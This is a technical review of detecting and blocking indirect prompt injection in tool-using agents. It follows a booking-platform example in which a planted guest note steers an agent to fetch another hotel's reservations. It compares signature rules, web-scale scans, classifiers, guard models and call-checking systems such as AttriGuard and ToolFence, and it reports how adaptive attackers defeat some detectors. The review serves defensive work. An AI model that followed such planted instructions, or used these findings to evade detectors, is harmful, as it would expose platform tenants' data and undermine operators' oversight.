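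Munirathinam also ran the rules alone on 8,276 attacks from three outside collections, one of which he built from the five families. The rules flagged 63% of the attacks. By type, they caught about 99% of attempts to steal data and 92% of explicit overrides, but only 37% of subtler injections, which read like legitimate requests. On InjecAgent they caught 85%, and all the misses were direct-harm instructions without a wrapper.

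Data theft is easier to spot because the attacker often has to name an outside address or account. An instruction to add hotel B's arrivals to a list needs neither, so it is closer to the subtle injections. Guests also put email addresses and phone numbers in their notes for legitimate reasons, so a rule that flags them would produce many false alarms on a booking platform.

### Tests that resemble the rules

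Prompt-shield's writing-style detector shows how misleading a familiar test can be. It assumes that planted text has a different author from the surrounding document. It divides a document into overlapping 50-token windows, measures nine features in each, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, and looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring windows.

When Munirathinam added this writing-style detector to the rules, the combination caught all 30 attacks in his own documents, with no false alarms. But he had built those documents knowing what the detector measured, and many of the attacks used capital letters in otherwise calm business prose. He later made 50 new documents, 30 of which contained attacks written in the style of the surrounding text. On its own, the detector caught none of the 30 and flagged two of the 20 harmless documents.

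The rules, alignment and writing-style detectors together caught 22 of the 30 attacks. They found every attempt to steal data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only three of six instruction overrides and one of six attempts to extract the system prompt. Munirathinam wrote both the detector and the new test, and 30 attacks are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

Outside benchmarks are better, though they still favour a detector whose rules target familiar phrases. The enhanced half of InjecAgent puts more than a thousand attacks in the same wrapper, so one rule can catch them all, and these catches should not be counted as separate successes. To test whether a detector handles unfamiliar attacks, researchers need to keep whole templates out of its development, since new instructions in an old wrapper are too easy to detect. Attackers can also adapt. When Munirathinam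 rewrote 20 attacks with knowledge of the alignment detector, the number the detector caught fell from 19 to none.

These benchmarks are also dated. Zhao and colleagues recreated attacks from AgentDojo and InjecAgent and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every one with no added defence. A detector that catches these attacks would have prevented nothing for agents that use either model, but it could still protect an agent that runs on a weaker one.

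### Scans of the public web

Khodayari and colleagues used signatures to estimate how common injections are on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases. They reviewed the 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. The other matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Of the 999 websites with a match, 285 had a real injection.

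57% of the matches were false alarms, even though the search wrongly flagged only about nine pages in every million, because real injections were even rarer, at about eight pages in a million.

With two further sources, the researchers confirmed 15,387 injections in total. About half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. The researchers counted every header match as an injection without reviewing its context. Many agents probably never pass headers to their models, so these injections may have had little chance of working.

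A count of injections is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Of the 15,387 injections, the researchers classified only 13 as attempts to extract data, compared with 4,093 as attempts to protect content from reuse and 3,096 as attempts to unmask AI bots. The most common template, used 3,504 times, is a request for random numbers. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites.

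The searches also affect what researchers find. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that tell the model to abandon its task, and they report that 99% of the injections they found do this. They also sorted all the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of cases. This concentration holds for the texts they found, but their search would have missed a polite request like the one about the shuttle bus.

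Google also scanned Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. It searched for common phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be as small as from 25 cases to 33.

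Palo Alto Networks gives percentages from its own monitoring, again without a total. It reports that 37.8% of injections were in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% in parts of a page that browsers don't display. The two groups used different data and search methods, so neither figure describes the web as a whole. Palo Alto Networks also gives conflicting figures for attempts to get past AI content moderators, with 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart.

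Templates shared across several domains may come from organised tooling, or from people copying amusing or useful text from one another. The security firm Forcepoint thinks they suggest organised tooling, according to Help Net Security. But one template, which Khodayari and colleagues found on 1,018 websites, tells the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely. This seems more like a trick that annoyed site owners have passed around than a criminal campaign.

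### The case for signatures

Signature matching is fast and takes little compute. Khodayari and colleagues considered trained detectors but found that they needed too much compute for so many pages. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which searches for thousands of phrases in a single pass, so adding another phrase barely slows it. Collecting the data took 50 parallel workers about four weeks, at roughly 500 pages a second including downloads. A booking platform with 100,000 notes a day could check all of them without a noticeable delay.

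Alarms from signatures are also easy to explain. The detector can show an operator which rule matched and on which words, so the operator can quickly see that the newsletter was harmless and correct the rule. It is much harder to tell why a trained classifier gave the newsletter a score of 0.93.

An operator can also add a rule within minutes of an incident and test it on last month's notes before switching it on. Services can share rules, as antivirus companies do. Prompt-shield distributes new rules in a digitally signed file, so each installation can check who published them. A new rule only covers attacks that resemble a known one, but criminals often reuse text that has worked.

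Some of the best rules don't depend on wording. A rule that flags long hidden comments before an agent reads them would have caught the planted text in the Azure DevOps attack, however the attacker had phrased it. It would also flag some harmless comments, but a reviewer could quickly dismiss these just by reading them.

Platforms can use signatures to choose which texts get a slower, more compute-intensive check, as Google did with Gemini. This saves a lot of computation, but attacks that the signatures miss never reach the second check. Guest notes are short, so it may be worth running the second check on all of them.

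## Classifiers and language models that read incoming text

A trained classifier learns from examples, so it can also flag wording that nobody has written a signature for. Its developers collect texts, label each one as an attack or harmless, and adjust the classifier's parameters (its internal numbers) until its output fits the labels. Given a guest's note, the classifier then returns a score, such as 0.8 on a scale where 1 means almost certainly an attack.

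The operator sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and software acts on every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless notes. The software can block the whole text, remove the suspicious part, or pass the text on with a warning. If the text is harmless, a warning wastes a few seconds of someone's attention, but blocking an arrivals list leaves the manager without the information she asked for.

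### Prompt Guard 2

Meta offers a free classifier, Prompt Guard 2, that detects prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). It has 86 million parameters, less than 1% of the 12 billion in a fairly small language model. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the company trained it on a large collection of known attacks in English and other languages. A version with 22 million parameters suits developers who need only English and have little computing power, but it stops slightly fewer attacks. The classifier is part of a security toolkit that Meta uses in its own products and that *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents as a final layer of defence.

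Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier flags 0.1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag about 1% of harmless ten-segment texts.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, put Prompt Guard 2 in front of an agent as follows:

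1. The agent calls a tool, and the result comes back.
2. The classifier scores the result on its own, without the rest of the conversation.
3. If the safety score is at least 0.5, the result enters the context window unchanged.
4. If the score is lower, software replaces the entire result with a notice that it omitted the data because it detected a prompt injection.

In a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces, with the model Gemma 4 12B, the classifier reduced the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 84.5% of its tasks with or without the classifier, which suggests few harmful false alarms. But during attacks, the share of user tasks it completed fell from 64.0% to 42.9% with the classifier, because the notice that replaced the injection also replaced data the agent needed.

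On the booking platform, one planted note could therefore remove all 40 of tomorrow's arrivals from the agent's view. The guest who planted it could stop the manager's work even without stealing anything. The platform can limit the damage by scoring each note separately, so that it withholds only the flagged note and keeps the reservations.

Dhouib and colleagues also tested Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent's attacks, with and without their fixed wrapper. For an agent running on the model Nemotron 3 Nano, the classifier cut the success rate of the wrapped attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%. Without the wrapper, the rate only fell from 26.7% to 24.7%. The classifier seems to have reacted much more to the wrapper than to the harmful request inside it.

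### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

Known-answer detection tests whether a text actually diverts a language model:

1. Software chooses a random string of letters as a secret key.
2. It tells a separate model, the detection model, to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. It then adds the guest's note.
3. If the key appears in the reply, the software treats the note as clean. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed something in the note, so the software flags it.

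The detection model needs no tools, so an injection that diverts it can't change any records. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSentinel* that the method wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of attacks produced by an automated search. The method misses some attacks partly because an ordinary detection model can resist an injection that the agent's own model might follow. If the detection model ignores the injection and repeats the key, the software marks the note as clean.

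DataSentinel therefore fine-tunes the detection model to be easier to divert. Training alternates between generating difficult attacks and teaching the model to fail on them. Write *s* for the instruction to repeat the key *k*, *g* for the detection model, and *L* for a loss that is small when the model's output matches the key. The teaching step minimises the average of

−*L*(*k*, *g*(*s* + attacked text)) + β × *L*(*k*, *g*(*s* + clean text))

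The first term falls when the model fails to repeat the key after an attack, and the second falls when it repeats the key after a clean text. β sets the weight of false alarms relative to misses, and Liu and colleagues set it to 1. They trained on 500 summarisation tasks, which took about three hours on one graphics processor that cost roughly $0.90 to rent.

The test data covered seven language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, with 700 clean texts and 35,700 that contained attacks. DataSentinel wrongly flagged one clean text and missed at most 7% of attacks in any combination of tasks. Each check took 1.6 seconds, or 0.7 seconds with a smaller version, compared with 15.3 seconds for the main model's work.

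DataSentinel did much worse on agents' tool results. When Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran it on AgentDojo in *PromptArmor*, it missed 48.78% of contaminated results, though it flagged only 0.10% of clean ones. Three of these researchers had also worked on DataSentinel, so the re-test isn't independent, but their only obvious reason to make it look bad was to promote their new detector. Much of the drop is probably because DataSentinel was trained on short summarisation tasks, whereas AgentDojo's data includes emails and bank transactions, with injections that ask for tool calls.

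### PromptArmor

A simpler method is to prompt a language model to detect injected instructions in a text. When Liu and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, it flagged 89% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the task. Shi and colleagues got far better results with newer models and a more careful prompt. Their system, PromptArmor, sends each tool result to a guard model, which checks it for an injection and copies out any injected words. Software then deletes those words and passes the rest to the agent.

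The guard's copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software looks for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. This makes deletion more reliable, but in a long list of guest notes, the loose match might also delete harmless text between the matching words.

The PromptArmor evaluation used 629 attack scenarios from AgentDojo, each with four attack templates, and an agent running on GPT-4.1. With GPT-4o as the guard, PromptArmor flagged 0.07% of clean tool results and missed 0.23% of contaminated ones. The attack success rate fell from 54.53% to 0.47%. The agent also completed 68.7% of its users' tasks during attacks, up from 64.3%, because it still had the useful part of the data.

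Error rates vary widely between guard models. GPT-3.5 flagged 11% of clean results and missed 16% of contaminated ones, even with a definition of prompt injection in its prompt. Without the definition, it missed 60%. The smallest open model tested, Qwen3 0.6B, flagged 63% of clean results; with reasoning mode on, it instead missed 76% of attacks. Qwen3 32B had error rates close to zero with or without reasoning, so a platform can run a good guard on its own hardware if the model isn't too small.

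The guard reads the attacker's text, so an injection could divert it too. GPT-4.1 was vulnerable to about 55% of the attacks when it ran the agent without defenses, yet it worked well as a guard, probably partly because the guard has one narrow job and these attacks were aimed at the agent.

Another concern is that the guard models might have seen AgentDojo during training. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of each text in the benchmark and compared its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to suggest memorisation. This is decent evidence that GPT-4.1 had not memorised the texts, but it may still have learned the attack templates, which appear in many papers.

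### Tool-result parsing and CheckTool

Tools often return more than the agent needs. An agent emailing a guest needs the address, but the tool may return the guest's whole profile, including comments where someone could plant instructions. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a step called ParseData that filters out the excess. Before a tool call, a language model writes down which data the agent expects, in what format and within what limits. After the call, the model extracts the data that fits this description, and the agent sees only the extract.

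In a list of arrivals, the date must be formatted as a date and the room number must be a number, which leaves little space for an injected instruction. Special requests are harder to filter this way because they are free text that the manager asked to see, so parsing would keep them.

Yu and colleagues designed a second step, CheckTool, for free text of this kind. It gives the text to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, the software either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that prompted the call. Otherwise, the text goes to the agent.

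They tested both steps on AgentDojo with three models. The attacks in this table imitate an important message from the user, and the defended agents ran ParseData followed by CheckTool:

| Agent's model | Tasks completed without attacks, undefended | Tasks completed without attacks, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
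| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The attacks almost stopped working, but Qwen3 also lost nearly half of its useful work. Few operators would accept that, since most tool results on a real platform contain no attack. CheckTool caused more of the loss than ParseData. Qwen3 completed 42.3% of tasks with CheckTool alone and 63.9% with ParseData alone. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted it. These are the developers' own results, and they measure the whole agent's performance, so they don't give detection and false-positive rates for each step.

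Neither step is meant to catch false information planted by an attacker. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor, and the contact record contains an attacker's email address. The address has the right format, and the agent makes only the call the user requested. A false hotel identifier in a record could lead the manager's agent from hotel A to hotel B in the same way.

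### An independent comparison

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors in *AttriGuard*, using 92 user tasks and 882 attack cases from AgentDojo. They had some interest in the detectors doing badly, because the paper presents their own defence, which checks proposed tool calls. The table gives their results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Familiar" attacks tell the model to ignore previous instructions, and "imitation" attacks pose as an important message from the user.

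| Detector | Tasks completed without attacks | Familiar attacks that succeeded | Imitation attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 1.5% | 33.0% | 11.5 |
| PI Detector (a trained classifier) | 32.6% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 8.6 |
| PromptGuard | 40.2% | 1.4% | 19.8% | 10.1 |
| DataSentinel | 51.1% | 1.1% | 26.1% | 25.8 |
| PromptArmor | 54.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 21.1 |

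PromptArmor again performed well. With it, the agent completed only three fewer of the 92 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance, but took almost twice as long. DataSentinel more than doubled the time and stopped only about a fifth of the imitation attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The classifiers saved time, partly because they shortened the text the agent had to read.

The PromptGuard result conflicts with the tests by Dhouib and colleagues, in which Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce the number of tasks Gemma completed on the same benchmark. In the tests by He and colleagues, the agent completed 16 fewer tasks. The agents ran on different models, and He and colleagues may have used an earlier version of the classifier. Versions differ a lot. The first Prompt Guard flagged between 60% and 100% of the clean texts in the tests by Liu and colleagues, so an operator should check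 which version a published figure refers to.

### Attacks and data missing from the training set

Gemini resisted nearly all the familiar attacks without help but needed protection from the imitation attacks, against which PromptGuard and DataSentinel were both weak. He and colleagues conclude that detectors often learn the wording of well-known attacks and don't generalise to instructions that sound like ordinary work. PromptArmor is an exception in this table, but they suspect that recent models have seen these fixed templates during training. In one of their examples, an injection written as routine company procedure got past PromptArmor.

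Unfamiliar harmless text can also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,000 texts from one summarisation dataset, half of which contained attacks. It flagged none of the clean test texts from the same dataset, but 73% of the clean texts from a dataset for detecting hate speech. A detector that performs well on emails or web pages might therefore do badly on guest notes, which are short, informal and written in many languages. The platform can check this before deployment by running the detector on a sample of its past notes.

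### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts would raise mostly false alarms on both guest notes and tool results. If the platform's agents receive 1,000,000 tool results a day, 100 of them malicious, the detector would miss 5 attacks and raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

In general, if *b* is the share of results that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

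share of alarms that are real = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is one in 10,000, improving the detection rate hardly helps. A detector that caught every attack would raise five more true alarms and still raise 9,999 false ones. But cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms are real. At one minute per alarm, review would take 168 hours a day at the higher false-positive rate and a little over three hours at the lower one.

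The next table applies the error rates that Shi and colleagues measured on AgentDojo to the same million results:

| Detector | False alarms | Attacks missed (of 100) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 700 | 0.2 | 12% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 3,400 | 0.5 | 2.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 5,599 | 0.1 | 1.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 112,389 | 16 | 0.07% |
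| DataSentinel | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |
| Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier | 284,072 | 22 | 0.03% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both have error rates below 1% in the original results, but at this scale GPT-4.1 raises eight times as many false alarms as GPT-4o. DataSentinel's alarms are more likely to be real than GPT-4.1's, even though it misses about half the attacks, so the share of real alarms alone is a poor way to rank detectors.

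These projections assume that the benchmark's rates hold on a live service. Attacks may also be rarer than 100 in a million. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in a million. At that frequency, even with a 0.01% false-positive rate, only about 7% of a detector's alarms would be real injections.

A false-positive rate this low is also hard to verify. DataSentinel's one false alarm in 700 clean texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. An operator would need to run a detector on about 30,000 harmless results without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.01%. A busy platform handles that many in an hour, but someone would have to confirm that any flagged results were harmless.

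When software acts on alarms without human review, false alarms interrupt work. If a typical task needs five tool results, a 1% false-positive rate affects nearly 5% of tasks, while a rate of 0.01% affects about one in 2,000. Like signatures, a small classifier can screen results first and pass only the flagged ones to a stronger guard model. In the example, the guard would check about 10,100 results a day instead of a million. Both models would still flag some harmless results, because the same wording can mislead both.

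### Harmless text that contains instructions

A hotel guest's special request is itself an instruction, such as "Please ignore my earlier request, we need twin beds after all." The note is harmless, but its wording resembles a classic injection, and blocking it would give the guest the wrong room.

Other tools return instructions that the agent has to follow. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a service that asks the user to confirm a change by entering a code sent to their inbox. If a detector flags that request, the agent can't finish the task. The detector has to distinguish instructions the user would want followed from those they wouldn't, and often can't do so from the text alone. For example, "Move this booking to hotel B" may be a legitimate request from a guest who booked the wrong hotel.

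Some classifiers block far too much harmless text. Protect AI's classifier flagged 28% of clean tool results in tests by Shi and colleagues. When Yu and colleagues used it to screen incoming text for an agent running on Qwen3 32B, the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack fell from 83.5% to 37.1%.

Prompt Guard 2, by contrast, rarely blocked legitimate content but let many attacks through when Dhouib and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside content may include instructions that the agent must follow. Gemma completed 60.0% of its tasks with the classifier and 61.7% without it. The classifier reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.4% to 37.9%.

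How a system responds to an alarm can reduce the harm from over-blocking. On the booking platform, software could hide a flagged note from the agent and alert the manager that a guest has a request she should read herself. If the alarm is false, she spends a moment reading the note, and the hotel still receives the request.

### When attackers adapt

All these results come from fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the defence. Using a method adapted from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), He and colleagues let attackers with full knowledge of a defence refine their text over many attempts. These attacks succeeded 29.5% to 82.0% of the time against defences that had excelled against fixed attacks.

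Developers report lower figures from their own adaptive tests. Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.34% for PromptArmor against an automated attacker. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of adapted attacks on six of its seven tasks, but on the seventh it missed 87% when the attacker's task was the same kind as the user's. That exception matters for tenants because fetching hotel B's arrivals is the same kind of task as fetching hotel A's. Developers' tests also tend to be easier than tests by people trying to break the defence, so planning for the higher range is safer.

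An attacker who sees everything is unlikely in practice, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and a hotel guest normally can't see the manager's agent at work. But a shared service offers less protection than a private one, because an attacker may be able to open a customer account and test notes against an agent with the same detector, much as the attacker at Mittwald opened test accounts. The platform can watch for accounts that trigger many alarms, so the detector has some value even when it eventually fails.

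The other reply is that a detector can be combined with a partly resistant model, so that each supports the other. Liu and colleagues argue that making an agent's model fully resistant while keeping it useful is still an open problem. If a detector misses 20% of attacks and the model follows 10% of those, 2% of all attacks succeed. The real figure may be higher, because an attacker who adapts will look for text that defeats both.

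Training can make the model itself more resistant. Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma to respond to a tool result containing an injection as it would have responded to the clean version. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell by only one percentage point. They tested only fixed attacks, and the method requires access to the model's parameters. They warn that such training can't replace access controls and tools with minimal privileges.

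The same warning applies to detectors. If a detector misses a note with instructions to retrieve hotel B's reservations, the entitlement check won't stop the call. Another check therefore has to compare the call with the manager's task.

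## Judging the tool call the agent proposes

Suppose a text detector misses the planted note about the shuttle bus, which contains an instruction to put hotel B's arrivals on the same list as hotel A's. If the agent follows the note, it writes a call to `get_reservations` with hotel B as the argument. Before the call runs, software can still check whether it follows from the manager's request and stop it if it doesn't, without having to decide whether a text is malicious. The manager asked for a list of tomorrow's arrivals while she was working in hotel A.

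Judging the proposed call is in one respect easier than classifying text, because a guest can phrase an instruction in many ways, but if it works, it always leads to the same tool name and the same argument. It is harder to determine what the manager's task permits, since her request may be one short sentence that doesn't name the hotel. The checks also require that request as input, and an MCP server normally doesn't receive it, so a platform can use them only where it runs the agent itself.

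Many injections make an agent use a tool that its task doesn't need, such as a payment tool during a summarising task. The hotel B call is harder to spot because the task needs `get_reservations` and only a value has changed. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this within-tool hijacking in *ToolFence*. They sorted the 629 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces, and found that 524 required an extra tool, 85 reused the task's own tools with different values, and 20 involved no comparable tool call. An average over the whole benchmark is therefore a poor guide to attacks like the hotel B call.

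### A second model that compares the call with the task

The simplest check gives each proposed call to a second model. Li and colleagues tested a judge of this kind for comparison with their own system. It works as follows:

1. Software sends the judge the user's request, the tool's description and the proposed arguments.
2. It labels each argument with its source: the user, if the value appears word for word in the request; a particular tool, if the agent copied the value from that tool's output; or the model, if neither applies. It can attach an excerpt of up to 400 characters from the source.
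3. The judge answers "allow" or "deny" with a short reason, and denies the call if unsure.

For the hotel B call, the label would show that the identifier came from the output of `get_reservations`, which contained the guest's note. The judge should refuse the call, because its instructions are to refuse a target that neither the request nor a source named in the request supports. But the instructions also describe reading as low risk and say not to refuse a lookup just because the user didn't spell it out, so a judge could let the call through.

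The judge could also refuse the legitimate call. If the manager's request doesn't name hotel A, then A appears to be a value the model produced, which is a reason to refuse under the judge's instructions. To prevent this, the software would have to include the hotel she is working in as part of the judge's input.

On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of application, the judge reduced the attack success rate from 45.4% to 7.0% for an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B. During attacks, the agent completed 42.0% of its tasks with the judge and 40.1% without a defence. Each task needed 2.8 calls to the judge on average and took 3.6 times as long. The judge receives less of the attacker's text than the agent does, but the excerpts can still contain some of it, so an injection could also influence the judge.

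### Re-running the step with the user's request hidden

A developer can test a proposed call by running the step again under changed conditions and checking whether the agent still proposes it, rather than asking a model whether the call looks reasonable. MELON (Zhu et al., 2025) replaces the user's request with a neutral task and gives the model the same tool results. If the model proposes the same call as before, the tool results probably prompted it, so MELON treats the call as an attack.

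In the hotel example, the second run would contain hotel A's reservations and the guest's note but not the manager's request. If the model again tries to fetch hotel B's arrivals, MELON flags the call. MELON could miss a note that works only together with the manager's request. It could also flag a legitimate instruction in a tool result, such as a website's request for a confirmation code, because the model may follow that instruction whatever its task.

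MELON's results depend heavily on the agent's model. In tests by He and colleagues on AgentDojo, averaged over four attack templates, it cut the attack success rate from 16.9% to 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only from 15.5% to 10.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. With MELON, Gemini took 16.6 seconds per task instead of 11.5 and completed fewer tasks during attacks (34.7% instead of 42.7%). When attackers could adapt their text to the defence, they succeeded in 50 of 61 cases with Gemini. These figures come from researchers promoting a rival method, AttriGuard.

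### Re-running the step with the retrieved text changed

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and changes the retrieved text. He and colleagues start from the idea that the manager's request should be the main reason for a call, while tool results supply facts. They define the control effect of the retrieved text on a call *c* at step *t* as

CE_t(*c*) = log *p*_t(*c*) − log *p*_t⁰(*c*)

Here *p*_t(*c*) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading everything so far. *p*_t⁰(*c*) is the probability if the agent could still use the facts in the retrieved text but the text could no longer steer it. If the guest's note raised the probability of a call for hotel B from 1% to 50%, the control effect would be log 50, or about 3.9. If the manager had asked for hotel B herself, both probabilities would be high and the control effect would be close to zero.

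Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, and no one can produce a version of a text that keeps every fact and has no power to steer. AttriGuard therefore approximates the comparison with an extra run:

1. The agent proposes its next calls as usual.
2. Another model rewrites the latest tool results. It turns structured data, which can resemble a ready-made tool call, into ordinary sentences, and turns instructions into reports of what the text says. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one action requires another.
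3. The agent's model receives the user's request, the agent's real earlier calls and the rewritten results, and proposes its next calls again. Keeping the real earlier calls stops the two runs from drifting apart.
4. Software looks for each original call in the second run. It blocks the call if the second run doesn't use that tool, and allows it if both the tool and the arguments match. If only the tool matches, a judge model decides whether the call fits the user's task.
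5. When the software blocks a call, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and continues.

After fetching hotel A's arrivals, the agent in the second run would probably just answer the manager without calling `get_reservations` again, so AttriGuard would block the call for hotel B. If hotel A's list was long and the agent in the second run called `get_reservations` for more of its rows, the tool would match but the hotel would not, and the judge would decide whether to allow the call for hotel B.

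The agent still works from the original text, so a crude rewrite does less harm. When He and colleagues made an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini work from the rewritten text alone, it completed 61.8% of its tasks when there were no attacks, compared with 70.6% under the normal procedure. The rewriting still has to be thorough, because 12.2% of attacks succeeded when it only turned structured data into sentences.

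The table gives AttriGuard's results on AgentDojo, with the attack figures averaged over the same four templates:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, undefended | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 16.9% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 57.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 54.3% |
| Tasks completed during attacks | 42.7% | 52.3% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
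| Seconds per task | 11.5 | 32.4 | 14.2 | 41.2 |

Attack success was also at or near zero with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Gemini's higher completion rate without attacks is odd, since the guard can only withhold calls. It may be partly due to an instruction AttriGuard adds that encourages the agent to make independent calls together.

AttriGuard causes more false alarms on long tasks because every call has to pass its own second run. Travel tasks can require up to 18 calls, and Llama completed roughly 20% fewer of them with AttriGuard.

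Attackers who adapted to AttriGuard succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. That is far better than MELON's result, though with so few cases the true rate for Gemini could be as high as about 16%. In every successful attack, the attacker's goal could pass for a useful step in the user's task. Fetching hotel B's arrivals for a shared shuttle bus could also pass for a useful step, so AttriGuard may do worse on the hotel case than it does on average.

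### Rules written before the agent reads outside text

Another approach is to decide what a task permits before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. ClawGuard, Zhao and colleagues' system for checking commands and addresses against lists of patterns, also does this. According to *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), it derives rules for the task from the user's goals and enforces them before tool calls. The guest's note can't influence the rules because they are set before the agent reads it.

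For the list of arrivals, such a rule might allow `get_reservations` for hotel A only. A call for hotel B would match neither of ClawGuard's lists, so the manager would see a request to approve it. If she read the request, she could easily recognise that the call was wrong. But Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, so her approval would be weak protection if she received many requests a day.

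Rules written in advance also work poorly for tasks that depend on what the agent finds. Suppose the manager asks for tomorrow's arrivals at whichever hotel the Rossi wedding party has booked. The agent has to look up the booking first, so the rule can't name the hotel. The rule could allow all three of her hotels, but then it would also allow a call to any of them that a guest's note had prompted.

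CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), is a strict version of this approach. One model turns the user's request into a program without seeing outside content, and a separate model extracts data from untrusted text. In tests by He and colleagues, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against it. But with CaMeL, Gemini completed only 38.0% of tasks when there were no attacks, compared with 57.6% undefended, and took 165 seconds per task instead of 11.5.

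A looser version, like capability gating, only restricts which tools the agent can use, so it can't stop the hotel B call. Li and colleagues found that such a filter was noticeably weaker against within-tool attacks than against attacks that needed an extra tool.

### Checks on each argument

ToolFence also starts with rules derived from the user's request, but its rules cover individual arguments. Before the agent starts work, a model reads the request and descriptions of the tools that the operator has reviewed. It then writes a list of permissions, which Li and colleagues call capabilities. (These are records in the checking software, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.) Each has the form

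γ = (tool, *op*, *ef*, *r*, *E*, κ, {*p*ᵢ ↦ βᵢ})

The operation *op* and effect *ef* describe what the tool does, such as reading data or moving money. *r* records whether the permission is reusable, *E* lists the evidence the call depends on, and κ is the number of times the agent may use it. The last part gives a rule βᵢ for every argument *p*ᵢ:

- The argument must equal a value from the request or from a trusted record that existed before the task.
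- Its value must come from the output of a particular tool during this task.
- The agent may choose it freely.

For the manager's task, one permission would cover `get_reservations`. It would set the date to tomorrow and let the agent choose the number of rows. Her request doesn't name hotel A, so the hotel would have to come from a trusted record, such as her session.

When the agent proposes a call *c*, ordinary software compares it with a permission γ and the current state of the task, μ:

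*g*(*c*, γ, μ) = StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (κ_free > 0)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the call runs only if every condition holds. The call must come at the right stage of the task, the tool and its effect must match the permission, and every argument must satisfy its rule. The permission must also have uses left, unless the call is a read. Li and colleagues implement this as a Petri net, a model of a process in which a step can happen only when the right tokens are in place. Tool results enter the net as data and can't create a permission.

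The hotel B call fails BindOK because B is not A. The wording of the note makes no difference, since the software only compares two identifiers.

If the agent needs a kind of call that its permissions don't cover, a separate model reviews the request and can add a permission for that task. The reviewer sees which tool the agent wants and where each value would have to come from, but the description of the arguments omits the values. When permissions couldn't be added this way, an agent using Llama 3.3 70B completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack on the ASB benchmark, compared with 44.3% for the full system.

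Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. These results are for agents running on Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ToolFence | Tasks completed without attacks, undefended | Tasks completed without attacks, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: text in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
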